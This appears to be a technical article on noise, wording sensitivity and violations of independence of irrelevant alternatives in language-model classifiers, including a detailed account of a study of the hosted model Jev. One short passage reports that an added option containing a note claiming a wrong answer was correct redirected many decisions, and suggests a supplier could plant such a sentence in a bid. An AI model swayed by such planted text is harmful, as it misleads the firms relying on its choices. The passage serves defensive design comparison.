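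### Why hosted models vary at temperature zero

At temperature 0, identical prompts should give identical answers, but with hosted models they often don't.

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding loses the 0.1, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

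Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that unpredictable finishing times among the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) do not cause the order to vary when a language model answers a prompt, although many people assume they do. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

The order of the additions changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The software divides the additions differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem, because the seed controls only the random draw of tokens.

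Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen 3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". After the researchers switched to routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

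Those routines are slower, and in a speed test with a smaller model, the time rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running open models. Users of a closed model depend on the provider for such an option. Hardware can matter too. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites experiments in which the type and number of GPUs changed the answers of reasoning models that always picked the top token.

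In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small Qwen 2.5 model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and measured how much batching changed the gap between the scores of the top two tokens. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the change in the gap had a standard deviation of 0.084 nats, and about half the changes were exactly zero. In a 32-bit format, the changes were thousands of times smaller, and the top token never changed.

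A change of 0.084 nats moves an even split only to 52% against 48% at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it can reverse the answer, but only when the two scores are almost tied. In one run with a more precise 16-bit format, all 62 reversals occurred where the scores were less than 0.05 nats apart. IIA tests are vulnerable to these reversals because they work best with focal pairs that are close to even.

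Batching noise differs from ordinary random noise because the calculation gives the same result every time for a given batch size and prompt length. Repeats sent when the server is quiet may therefore all agree, making the noise look smaller than it is. If the researcher then tests the larger menu at a busy hour, the difference in server load can look like an effect of the added option. Randomizing the order of calls across both menus and spreading them over time reduces this risk.

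The noise can also differ between the menus because adding an option lengthens the prompt, so each menu needs its own repeats. In a related Qwen model, running a 384-token text in a batch of 16 instead of alone changed the score gap at 54% of positions, but doing the same with a 512-token text changed it at none.

### Noise alone produces a shift

Even if adding Z has no effect, the measured shift will rarely be exactly zero. Suppose the noise in each menu's log-odds has a standard deviation of 0.11 nats. The shift is the difference between two such measurements, so their variances add:

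√(0.11² + 0.11²) = 0.16 nats

This is the root-mean-square (RMS) shift, the square root of the average squared shift, when there is no underlying change. It is close to the 0.15 to 0.17 nats of noise that Rajput and colleagues measured in Jev for the same kind of comparison.

If the noise follows a bell curve, the average absolute shift is about 0.12 nats, because taking absolute values stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling. Testing more messages, even 10,000, would leave the average at about 0.12 nats and narrow its confidence interval, which would make the false effect look more convincing.

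Subtracting 0.12 nats from the average absolute shift doesn't solve the problem. If the true shift is 0.30 nats for every message, noise of this size seldom reverses the sign, so the errors mostly cancel and the average absolute shift stays at about 0.30. Subtracting 0.12 would give 0.18, which is much too small.

### Subtracting the noise from the squared shift

Squares are easier to correct because the variances of independent errors add. The method requires measuring each menu twice.

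Let d be the true shift. Let e_S and e_L be the errors in the first measurements of the smaller and larger menus, with variances s_S² and s_L². Then

measured shift = d + e_L − e_S

If the errors are independent and average zero, all the cross terms in the square average zero, which leaves

average of (measured shift)² = d² + s_L² + s_S²

The last two terms are the excess caused by noise, and the repeats can estimate them. Let r_L be the difference between the two measurements of the larger menu. The true log-odds cancel, so r_L contains only two independent errors, and r_L² averages 2 × s_L². In the same way, r_S² averages 2 × s_S² for the smaller menu. Half the sum of the two squared differences therefore averages s_L² + s_S², which is exactly the excess. Subtracting it gives

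squared excess = (measured shift)² − (r_L² + r_S²) / 2

average of squared excess = d²

With noise of 0.11 nats in each menu and no true shift, the squared shift and the correction both average 0.024, so their difference averages zero. With a true shift of 0.30 nats, the squared shift averages 0.114. Subtracting the correction of 0.024 leaves 0.090, and the square root of that is the true shift of 0.30 nats.

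The proof holds for any noise distribution, even if one menu is noisier than the other. It fails if the errors are not independent, for example if the provider caches the first response and returns it again. The repeat difference is then zero, and the formula subtracts too little.

The result for a single case can be negative. If the measured shift is 0.10 nats and the repeat differences are 0.20 and 0.10, the squared excess is 0.010 − 0.025 = −0.015. The researcher should keep negative values, because replacing them with zero would bias the average upwards again. The researcher takes the square root only after averaging over all the cases, which gives the RMS true shift.

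Researchers can also average the two measurements of each menu before calculating the shift. This halves the noise variance, so the correction becomes a quarter of r_L² + r_S². With sampled answers, they can get the two measurements by randomly splitting each menu's answers in half.

### Noise can also look like an effect of wording

The same inflation affects estimates of how much wording matters. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied models that decide which of two responses is better. They tested every wording with both orders of the responses and repeated each call. They then split the chance that two verdicts on the same pair disagree into parts due to wording, order, their interaction and differences between identical calls.

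One check used identical prompts with different labels, so the true contribution of wording was zero. With two calls per prompt and order, the uncorrected estimate of that contribution for a Qwen model was 0.041. A correction based on comparing separate calls reduced it to −0.005.

The correction made a large difference when the researchers lowered the temperature of Qwen 3.6 27B from 1 to 0. The chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%, but the wording part rose from 0.011 to 0.054. The uncorrected estimate stayed at 0.055 because the fall in noise offset the rise in the wording part. The wording part also rose in a Gemma 4 model, and it rose again in both models in tests with new questions and prompts.

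A simple example explains the rise. If one wording gives response A a probability of 55% and another gives it 45%, the two wordings produce A at similar rates at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the first wording always produces A and the second never does. Lowering the temperature to make a model's choices more repeatable can therefore make them more dependent on wording.

### How wording changed the choice between two flights

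*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024, revised November 2026) measured the effect of wording in four open-weight models: Qwen 3.8 27B, Meta's Muse Glimmer, and Google's Gemma 4 31B and 12B. The main question offers a choice between flight A ($200, five hours) and flight B ($350, two hours). The model answers with one letter, and Mohammadi reads the token probabilities directly, so sampling adds no noise.

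Inserting four invisible characters (zero-width spaces) after the question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. This shifted the log-odds by 0.37 nats and made the cheaper flight the most likely answer. A fifth zero-width space brought the probability to exactly 0.500. In Gemma 4 12B, five blank lines cut the probability of the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593, a log-odds shift of −2.0 nats.

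Mohammadi chose these two cases because they were striking, but the sensitivity was widespread. The question had 16 versions with different prices and travel times, and each was tested with four different numbers of extra line breaks. In Muse Glimmer and both Gemma models, at least one of those four changed the log-odds in every version.

To compare wording with a real change, Mohammadi made ten small edits, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at" or a comma with a semicolon, and also changed flight A's price by $150. Because an edit's effect can depend on which others are present, Mohammadi used the Shapley value, which averages the effect over every possible order of the edits. In Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together had more influence than the price change in half of the 16 versions. In the Gemma models, the price change had more influence in three quarters of the versions.

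The wording also changed the effect of the price. For the main question, raising flight A's price by $150 lowered Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 3.25 nats with the original wording and by 2.50 nats after all ten edits.

A second analysis divided the credit for an answer among all the words in the prompt, using a prompt with underscores in place of the words as the baseline. For Muse Glimmer's answer to the main question, the two prices and two travel times received 11% of the credit. This doesn't mean the model ignored them, since all four models chose the better flight whenever one was better on price or travel time and no worse on the other. The share depends on how the researcher groups the words. In Qwen, the median share for the prices and times was 19% with every word counted separately and 65% with all the other words pooled.

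Describing the respondent also had a large effect. Adding "You are a consumer" before the question lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562, although the sentence gave no information about the person's tastes.

#### A cue that worked in both directions

The most useful result for menu tests comes from adding the word "only" to a price, as in "costs only $200", which should make the price seem smaller. With the original wording, adding "only" raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, the same change that the four invisible characters produced.

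Mohammadi then repeated the test with every combination of the ten edits, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equivalent wordings. The cue lowered the probability of choosing the cheaper flight in 429 of them, left it unchanged in 248 and raised it in 347. The table shows the results for all four models on the same question. A positive shift means the cheaper flight became more likely to be chosen.

| Model | Shift with the original wording (nats) | Average shift over 1,024 wordings (nats) | Lowered | Unchanged | Raised |
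|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 0.38 | −0.01 | 429 | 248 | 347 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | −0.38 | −0.13 | 334 | 557 | 133 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −3.44 | −3.02 | 1,021 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | −1.00 | −3.04 | 994 | 7 | 23 |

Anyone who tested Muse Glimmer with only the original wording would have reported that the cue works. The cue nearly always backfired in the Gemma models, but the original wording gave only a third of the average effect for Gemma 4 12B.

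For the "unchanged" column, Mohammadi counted any change in Qwen's scores smaller than 0.31 nats as zero, because technical factors such as batching could cause differences of up to that size. Muse Glimmer's log-odds mostly move in steps of 1/16 of a nat, which can hide small effects. The 1,024 wordings are combinations of only ten edits, so they are not independent of one another.

Every prompt offers exactly two flights, so the study tests wording rather than added options and provides no evidence for or against IIA. It does show that testing a small prompt change with only one wording can give the wrong size or even the wrong sign for the change's effect. Adding an option also changes the prompt, so its effect might depend on the wording in the same way. The invisible characters moved the log-odds by as much as many of the shifts that Rajput and colleagues found after adding a label to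 Jev's list.

### Crossing wordings with menus

A researcher can separate the effect of the added option from the effect of wording by testing each wording with and without the option and computing the shift within each wording.

Using the same wordings for both menus cancels any preference for X or Y that a wording adds equally to both. Suppose the log-odds of X over Y vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 1 nat, but the effect of adding Z varies by only 0.3 nats. With 20 wordings for the smaller menu and 20 different ones for the larger menu, the standard error of the average shift is about 0.32 nats. Using the same 20 wordings for both lowers it to about 0.07. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* describes a similar gain from comparing two models on the same questions, which can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

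The wordings should differ only in ways that don't matter to the decision, such as layout or the phrasing of the instruction. Adding "we need the goods urgently" to one template would create a different decision. Kishore suggests having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before data collection begins. Mohammadi left out an edit that changed "do you prefer" to "would you choose", because the two phrases arguably mean different things.

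Crossing can't remove the effect of the words that describe Z, since they appear only in the larger menu. The researcher can also describe Z differently in each wording. Adding the earlier control passage to each wording of the smaller menu shows the effect of the extra text.

### More wordings or more repeats

For one pair of bids, let s_w be the standard deviation of the true shift between wordings, and let s_r be the standard deviation of the noise in a shift measured with one call per menu. With W wordings and R repeats of each,

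standard error of the average shift = √(s_w² / W + s_r² / (W × R))

Suppose s_w is 0.3 nats and each menu has noise of 0.11 nats, which makes s_r 0.16 nats. Each design in the table uses 200 calls per menu.

| Wordings | Repeats of each | Standard error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.300 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.068 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.032 |

Using 20 wordings with 10 repeats each is more than four times as precise as using one wording with 200 repeats. With a single wording, the first term stays at 0.3² no matter how many times the researcher repeats the prompt.

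The single-wording design also hides the problem, because all its measurements come from the same text. A researcher who looked only at the spread between repeats would report a standard error of 0.16/√200, or 0.011 nats. That is correct for that exact template, but about 27 times too small for a claim about wordings in general.

To find the standard error with several wordings, the researcher calculates the average shift for each wording, takes the standard deviation of these W averages and divides it by √W. The result already includes the repeat noise.

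Using more wordings helps less when the researcher has to count sampled answers. If X and Y are about equally likely, a single answer from each menu contributes a variance of about 8 to the shift, compared with 0.024 for token probabilities. The standard error becomes 0.36 nats with 200 answers per menu for one wording, and 0.21 with 10 answers per menu for each of 20 wordings. Ten answers are also too few to calculate reliable log-odds for each wording, so it is better to fit one logistic regression to all the answers, letting both the starting odds and the effect of Z vary between wordings.

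A handful of wordings gives only a rough estimate of how much wording matters. In Kishore's simulation, which used four wordings, the 95% interval for the variance in average scores between wordings ran from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten carefully checked wordings. Near-copies of one template add little because they tend to share the same errors.

### When the direction depends on the wording

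To find out whether an average shift near zero hides shifts in opposite directions, the researcher has to estimate s_w. The observed variance of the shifts between wordings includes repeat noise, so

s_w² = observed variance between wordings − s_r² / R

Suppose the shifts for 20 wordings have a mean of 0.02 nats and a standard deviation of 0.31. With 10 repeats and s_r at 0.16, repeat noise accounts for only 0.003 of the observed variance of 0.096, so s_w is about 0.31. The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from −0.13 to 0.17 nats. Reporting only that interval would suggest that Z has little effect, although Z typically shifts the log-odds by about 0.3 nats within a wording.

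The next table shows three possible patterns, assuming the true shifts follow a bell curve. The RMS shift combines the average and the spread, since its square is the squared average plus s_w².

| Average shift (nats) | Spread between wordings, s_w (nats) | RMS shift (nats) | Wordings with a negative shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.41 | Almost none |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 25% |
| 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |

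In the first case, the average and its confidence interval describe the effect well, and the researcher can say that adding Z favours X. In the second, the researcher can also make a claim about the average, but should note that adding Z favours Y in about a quarter of wordings. In the third, the researcher should report the RMS shift and say that the direction depends on the wording.

Finding both positive and negative shifts is not enough to show that the direction really changes between wordings, because noise alone would produce about half of each if Z had no effect in any wording. A simple check is to split the repeats for each wording into two halves and see whether both give the same sign. The halves would agree for about half of the wordings if there were no true shifts, and much more often if there were real shifts that were large compared with the noise.

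The direction of the effect sometimes varies with a visible feature of the prompt. Adding Z might shift choices toward X in templates that mention quality first and toward Y in those that mention delivery speed first. The researcher can then report the two groups separately, but should confirm the pattern with new templates if they noticed it only after looking at the results.

Mohammadi uses "prompt hacking" to mean choosing a wording, deliberately or not, because of the result it produces. Muse Glimmer's 347 positive and 429 negative results show how much opportunity there can be for this. Fixing the list of wordings before the first call and publishing the shift for each one makes prompt hacking much harder.

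## A complete measurement, and where the dependence arises

Rajput and colleagues' test of Jev uses most of the methods described so far. Before measuring anything, they registered their hypotheses and fixed the messages, the added labels and the analysis code. They then made 299,463 calls for a total of $6.79. The results show how much a hosted model's odds depend on the menu, and studies of models with known designs help explain why.

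TypeSafe AI released Jev on 15 September 2026. Jev returns a probability for every label on the user's list, with no written answer. Tang and Zheng (2026) report in *Typed Decision Models* that the company has not published the model's architecture or training data, so outsiders can study only its inputs and outputs. The general definition of such models in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) allows each option's score to depend on the whole list, so users can't assume that IIA holds.

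### Design and decision rules

The messages came from three public collections in which every text has a known correct label. Rajput and colleagues used 1,000 banking requests with 77 possible labels, 1,000 requests from a collection with 150 labels, and 500 news items with four topics as a control. The focal pair for each message was the correct label and the strongest wrong label. The 647 contested messages, in which both labels had some support, were 319 banking requests, 254 requests from the 150-label collection and 74 news items.

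| Part of the study | What changed | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| One added option | Five kinds of label joined the focal pair, in all six orders | 115,000 |
| Neutral names | Names such as "Option 37" replaced the labels | 4,800 |
| Option count | The list grew from two options to 255 | 96,000 |
| Other questions | Up to 128 further questions shared the call | 30,000 |
| Yes/no scoring | Each option got its own yes-or-no question | 38,663 |
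| Drift check | The focal pair alone, repeated at the end | 15,000 |

The researchers shuffled the calls for the experiments together, so a change in the service during the run would have affected all the conditions alike. This mattered because the run stopped for about six hours when their account ran out of credit after 210,505 calls. The drift check found an average change of only 0.001 nats.

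They also wrote down in advance what would count as support for each prediction.

| Prediction | Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One added label shifts the odds by more than noise | The average squared shift, minus noise, is above zero | Supported in all ten tests |
| The shifts have a consistent direction | The 95% interval for the signed average excludes zero | Supported for four kinds of label out of five |
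| A paraphrase acts as Luce's form or its rival predicts | Two log-odds measures both match one model | Neither model matched |
| Longer lists cause larger shifts | The squared shift rises with each doubling of the list | Supported |
| Other questions in the call have no effect | The change in probability stays within a set margin | Supported in all nine versions |
| Yes/no scoring removes the shifts at no cost | Shifts stay below 0.10 nats and accuracy falls by less than two points | Shifts removed, but accuracy fell too far |

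### What one added label did

The sizes below are RMS shifts with the repeat noise removed by the squared-excess method. A positive average means the odds moved towards the correct label. The last two columns cover only the banking requests.

| Added label | RMS shift, banking and 150-label requests (nats) | Average shift, added label last | Average shift, added label first | Top answer changed | Probability taken |
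|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news topic | 0.20, 0.23 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Random label from the same collection | 0.20, 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.31, 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Similar to the rival | 0.32, 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Paraphrase of the rival | 0.52, 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 14.7% | 10.4% |

Run-to-run noise in the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17 nats, so the shifts were 1.2 to 3 times as large. Repeating an identical call changed the top answer about 1% of the time. On contested messages, the top answer changed in 14 to 16% of cases for most kinds of label and in 31% for the paraphrase.

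The label similar to the rival produced a similarity effect. An attraction effect would have moved the odds the other way, so the data rule it out for these labels. But these labels are a limited test of attraction, because a classic decoy is visibly worse than its target on stated attributes such as price, and a label such as "card arrival" has no attributes to compare.

A shift of 0.3 nats changes a probability of 70% to about 63% or 76%, depending on its direction, which can move it across a user's threshold.

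A second group, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026), has since found the same kind of dependence in Jev with other data. In *Prism-1*, they added one irrelevant option to questions from five benchmarks, which moved an average of 2.9 percentage points of probability between the original options. They then tried ten different irrelevant options on each question. In 10.9% of questions, at least one of the ten changed Jev's answer from one original option to another, compared with 5.1% when they sent identical copies of the question. About half of the apparent effect could therefore be noise, so a worst-case search should be compared with repeats of the unchanged question.

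### From two options to 255

Rajput and colleagues next lengthened the list in steps, keeping the focal pair in the first two places. They filled the remaining places either with unrelated labels or with labels from the same collection, switching to unrelated labels when the collection ran out.

| Number of options | 4 | 16 | 64 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMS shift, unrelated labels (nats) | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
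| RMS shift, related labels (nats) | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Average shift, unrelated labels (nats) | 0.06 | −0.04 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| Accuracy, unrelated labels | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.0% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy, related labels | 85.5% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 83.9% |

The shift grew with each doubling of the list, without levelling off. A shift of 1 nat changes a probability of 70% to 46% or 86%, depending on its direction, so a threshold chosen for a short list could be useless for a long one.

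At 255 options, unrelated labels moved the odds against the correct answer by 0.31 nats on average, while the RMS shift was 1.02 nats. The shifts for individual messages therefore had a standard deviation of √(1.02² − 0.31²), or about 0.97 nats, and many of them must have moved the odds toward the correct answer. Subtracting a fixed correction for the length of the list would remove little of the effect.

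Unrelated labels did more damage than related ones, which is surprising because a person sorting bank messages could dismiss "volcano" at a glance but would need to think about a second banking label. Rajput and colleagues do not explain the difference, and Jev's closed design makes it hard to investigate. TypeSafe describes a two-stage procedure for long lists that scores the options independently before choosing, but Tang and Zheng found no test of it in the 28 early papers they reviewed.

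The direction differs between models. *Rigel-Ladon* reports a similar experiment on Laya, an open model that reads all the options together. Each larger list contained the smaller ones, so the same correct label and rival were in every list. In the released version, the gap between their scores always grew in favour of the correct label, by 0.24 to 0.54 nats per doubling of the number of options. In a version the researchers had trained further, it grew by 0.80 to 2.07 nats per doubling. That version divides its scores by 5 before turning them into probabilities, so the log-odds a user sees grew by only 0.16 to 0.41.

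As options were added, accuracy in Laya fell more slowly than Luce's form would suggest. If the correct answer has odds of r to 1 against each of K − 1 equally strong rivals, its overall odds are r / (K − 1), so its log-odds fall by 1 for each unit rise in ln(K − 1). In Laya, they fell by only 0.68 to 0.88. This is weaker evidence against IIA than the change in the focal odds, because real rivals are not equally strong.

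Long lists also make a model more sensitive to the order of the options, according to *Consider, Then Choose* (2026). A study of option count should therefore report how it ordered each list.

### Limits of the Jev test

The results are for version 1.13.0 of one model, which sorted texts by the names of their labels. Every message had a correct answer, whereas two suppliers' bids may both be reasonable. A model could weigh price against speed quite differently from how it decides whether a message concerns a lost card. The study estimated the shifts only for the contested quarter of the messages.

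Rajput and colleagues did not test regularity, which they list as future work, but their figures imply that Jev violates it on some individual messages. The unrelated news topic took about 0.1% of the probability, so nearly everything that one focal label lost must have gone to the other. A shift of 0.2 nats would raise a label from 50% to about 55%, and regularity allows no rise. Repeat noise can't account for this, because the researchers had already removed it from the RMS shift.

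### The paraphrase test: Luce's form against elimination by aspects

Adding a paraphrase separates Luce's form from elimination by aspects, a theory of choice that Amos Tversky proposed in 1972 and that makes the opposite prediction. In Tversky's model, the chooser picks a desirable feature at random, with important features more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it, repeating this until one option is left.

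Suppose A's distinguishing features have a total weight of 2 and B's have a total weight of 1, so that A is chosen 2/3 of the time. If we add an exact copy of B, a chooser who starts with one of A's features eliminates both B and its copy. A chooser who starts with one of B's features eliminates A, and is then equally likely to choose B or its copy. A still gets 2/3, and the other two get 1/6 each. Luce's form gives the options values of 2, 1 and 1, so A falls to 1/2. Elimination by aspects therefore agrees with the commuter in the red bus and blue bus problem, for whom the second bus takes its share only from the first.

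The table applies both theories to Jev's average probabilities before the paraphrase arrived.

| | Before | Luce's prediction | Elimination by aspects | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 65.6% | 48.8% | 65.6% | 64.0% |
| Wrong label | 34.4% | 25.6% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Its paraphrase | | 25.6% | 17.2% | 12.4% |

The correct label kept almost all of its probability, much as Tversky's model predicts. But the paraphrase received only a third of the 36% it shared with the original wording, whereas Tversky's model predicts half.

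Rajput and colleagues summarised the result with two log-odds shifts. The focal pair's shift should be 0 nats under Luce's form and 0.69 under Tversky's elimination by aspects, and it was 0.365. The second shift compares the correct label with the wrong label and its paraphrase combined. It should be −0.69 under Luce's form and 0 under elimination by aspects, and it was −0.110. Jev is about halfway from Luce's form to elimination by aspects on the first measure and 84% of the way on the second.

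The evidence against Luce's form is stronger than the evidence against Tversky's elimination by aspects. Under Luce's form, the focal odds stay fixed whatever option is added, so a poor paraphrase can't explain the shift. Elimination by aspects predicts an even split only when the added option is an exact copy. A language model drafted these paraphrases, and some presumably described the label less well than the original did. Others described it better, since the paraphrase scored higher in 25% of messages. A version of elimination by aspects with partly overlapping features might fit, and the researchers suggest testing this by varying how close the paraphrase is to the original.

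### Scoring options separately or together

A network can score a list of options separately or jointly. In separate scoring, it processes the text with one option at a time, so no other option can affect that option's score. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. In joint scoring, it processes the text and the whole list together, so each score can depend on every option.

Separate scoring satisfies IIA automatically because the odds between two options depend only on their two scores. It also makes the rule easy to check. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026) points out that rescaling the scores for a longer list gives the exact probabilities for any shorter version of it. With a joint model, a researcher has to run the shorter list through the network again.

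Rajput and colleagues ran two small models on Jev's contested messages for comparison. Kev-4B scores options separately. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a general language model, had every option listed in its prompt, and the researchers read off the probability it assigned to each option's name.

| | Kev-4B | Jev | Qwen3.5-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS shift from one added option (nats) | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.20 to 0.52 | 0.70 to 1.10 |
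| Focal shift after adding a paraphrase (nats) | 0.005 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Accuracy with two options | 74.7% | 72.9% | 54.9% |
| Accuracy with 255 options, mostly unrelated | 57.8% | 62.7% | 49.7% |

If Jev scored each option separately and then rescaled the scores, its odds should have been about as stable as Kev-4B's. They weren't, so Rajput and colleagues infer that Jev probably encodes the options together. Jev's answers stay stable when other questions are included in the same call, which suggests that any influence between options stays within a single question's list.

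The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the three models differ in much more than how they process a list. Qwen3.5-4B-Base barely beat chance with two options, and a model that performs this close to chance might be unstable for that reason alone. Its average shift of −0.01 nats after a paraphrase doesn't show that it is stable either, since large shifts in opposite directions cancel in an average.

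Teng and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing the design while keeping the model the same. They trained Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B to score options in separate blocks of text that could not affect one another. Adding an irrelevant option then never changed the choice among the original ones. When they trained the same models with blocks that could affect one another, the added option changed 3.5% of Gemma's answers and 1.3% of Qwen's. This version also let the models read text in both directions, which lowered accuracy and might have contributed to the changes. In another version, they kept the usual reading direction and let each option draw only on the last token of the others. Even with this narrow connection, an added option changed 0.7% of Gemma's answers and 1.0% of Qwen's, which was enough to break the rule.

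That connection also lets the text of one option influence the choice between others. Teng and colleagues added an option containing a note that a particular wrong answer was correct. With separate scoring, it redirected none of the decisions, but in the other designs they compared, it redirected between 3% and 55%. A supplier could try the same thing with a sentence in a bid. Separate scoring would stop that sentence from affecting the scores of other bids, though the sentence could still raise the score of the supplier's own bid.

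Sometimes the dependence arises more simply, in the last step. The released version of Laya divides its scores by a temperature that changes with the length of the list. *Rigel-Ladon* gives the values as 1.91 for two options, 1.76 for three to five, 1.00 for six to ten, and 0.5 for more. If the scores of two options differed by 2 in every list, their log-odds would be 1.05 nats in a list of two, 2 nats in a list of six and 4 nats in a list of eleven. IIA would fail even if no option affected another's score. Jev could contain a similar step, but nobody outside the company can check.

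### When obeying the rule is the fault

IIA can be the wrong requirement when a list contains near-copies. Suppose a bank's model gives 60% to the correct label, 30% to "ATM locator" and 10% to a third label, and someone adds five exact copies of "ATM locator". With separate scoring, the relative values are 6 for the correct label, 3 for each of the six ATM labels and 1 for the third label. The correct label falls to 24%, and the ATM labels together get 72%.

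The odds of the correct label to the original ATM label are still 2 to 1, so the model satisfies IIA. But a system that acts only on probabilities above 50% would now send the message to a human, and one that adds up the ATM labels would choose the wrong service.

*Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (Ahmmed and Tuhin, 2026) calls this crowding and distinguishes it from changes inside the network. Crowding happens at the final softmax, where each copy adds another term to the total even if every score is unchanged. In a joint model, copies can also change the scores before the softmax.

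Adding five paraphrases of one wrong option to each of 100 four-option questions lowered accuracy from 96% to 57% in a small Qwen 3 model that scores options separately, and from 88% to 56% in Laya. The two drops look similar but respond to different remedies.

#### The separate scorer

Crowding alone can't explain the fall in the Qwen model, although Ahmmed and Tuhin attribute the fall to it. In the bank example, the correct label has a probability of only 24% but is still the most likely single answer, because each ATM label has 12%. When a model scores options separately, extra options can't change the order of the original ones, so a correct answer can lose first place only if a new option outscores it. The paraphrases must therefore have scored differently from the option they copied, and the five of them gave the wrong answer five more chances to outscore the correct one.

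Their remedy is to reduce the score of any option that has near-copies on the list:

adjusted score = score − ln c

Here c is the estimated number of versions of the option in the list, including the option itself, based on the similarity of the model's internal representations. In the bank example, c is 6 for each ATM label, so each label's value falls from 3 to 0.5. Together they count for 3 again, and the correct label returns to 60%. The remedy achieves this by deliberately violating IIA, raising the correct label's odds against the original ATM label from 2 to 12.

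This adjustment raised the Qwen model's accuracy with five paraphrases from 57% to 74%. It can restore an answer to first place when a paraphrase leads it by less than the reduction, which is at most ln 6, or 1.8 nats, for six versions. On a separate set of banking questions, the gain was smaller, from 43% to 51%, and accuracy without paraphrases fell from 75% to 72%.

#### The joint model

In Laya, the same adjustment left accuracy at 56%. The paraphrases had pushed a wrong option's score above the correct one's in 32 questions that the model had previously answered correctly. The wrong option led by an average of 1.19 nats, and its lead exceeded ln 6 in only six questions. Reducing only the copies' scores could have corrected most of the others.

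The adjustment corrected the answer to none of the 32 questions, because the model's internal representation of the correct option had also become similar to those of the copies. The estimated number of versions was 6.6 for the correct option and 5.2 for the copies, so the adjustment penalised the correct option more.

One of Ahmmed and Tuhin's examples shows how large the change can be. A customer asks about the interest rate and annual fee on a credit card. Laya assigns 91% to the card label and 3% to the ATM label. After five paraphrases of the ATM label are added to the list, the card label falls to 17% and the original ATM label rises to 58%. The odds shift by 4.7 nats towards the wrong answer. The example also violates regularity, because the probability of an existing option rises when options are added. Ahmmed and Tuhin selected this example as an illustration, and it is not an average.

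This is the opposite of Jev's response, where one paraphrase of the rival moved the odds towards the correct label. The studies used different models and different numbers of paraphrases, so we can't tell which difference matters. Together, the results show that knowing a model violates IIA isn't enough to predict which option a clone will help.

To repair Laya, Ahmmed and Tuhin blocked the options from affecting one another and retrained a small part of the model. Accuracy with five paraphrases rose from 56% to 74%, but accuracy without any fell from 88% to 78%. They then used the altered version only when two options had very similar wording, which kept accuracy at 88% without paraphrases and 74% with five. With 100 questions per condition, the confidence intervals for 56% and 74% overlap slightly. On the banking questions, the repair raised accuracy with five paraphrases only from 69%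 to 72%.

Removing duplicates before sending the list may be the simpler precaution. Teng and colleagues recommend this step for their separate scorer, which satisfies IIA and is therefore affected by crowding. This step requires deciding which options are duplicates, and a firm comparing bids might not want to merge similar offers from different suppliers.

### One yes-or-no question per option

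Users of Jev can't change its design, but they can ask about each option in a separate question. When Rajput and colleagues did this, the ratios between labels stayed almost fixed (discussed in the section on reading the choice), even with 128 options.

The overall loss in accuracy was 8.7 points, but the loss grew with the number of options. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 84.9% for choosing from a list, a loss of 15.6 points. Ties were not the reason, because even with full credit for every tie, accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 85.4% for the list.

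The "yes" probabilities also mean something different from the probabilities in a list. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave Jev 160 texts, each with three labels of which exactly one applied. The three separate "yes" probabilities added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. For the same label, the "yes" probability differed from the list probability by 0.09 on average. Rescaling the three answers to add up to 1 did not eliminate this difference. A threshold chosen for one format may therefore be wrong for the other.

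That does not make the list probabilities more accurate in every task. Tang and Zheng cite a study that used Jev to simulate a population's answers, in which rescaled yes/no answers matched the actual frequencies much more closely than probabilities from a list did.

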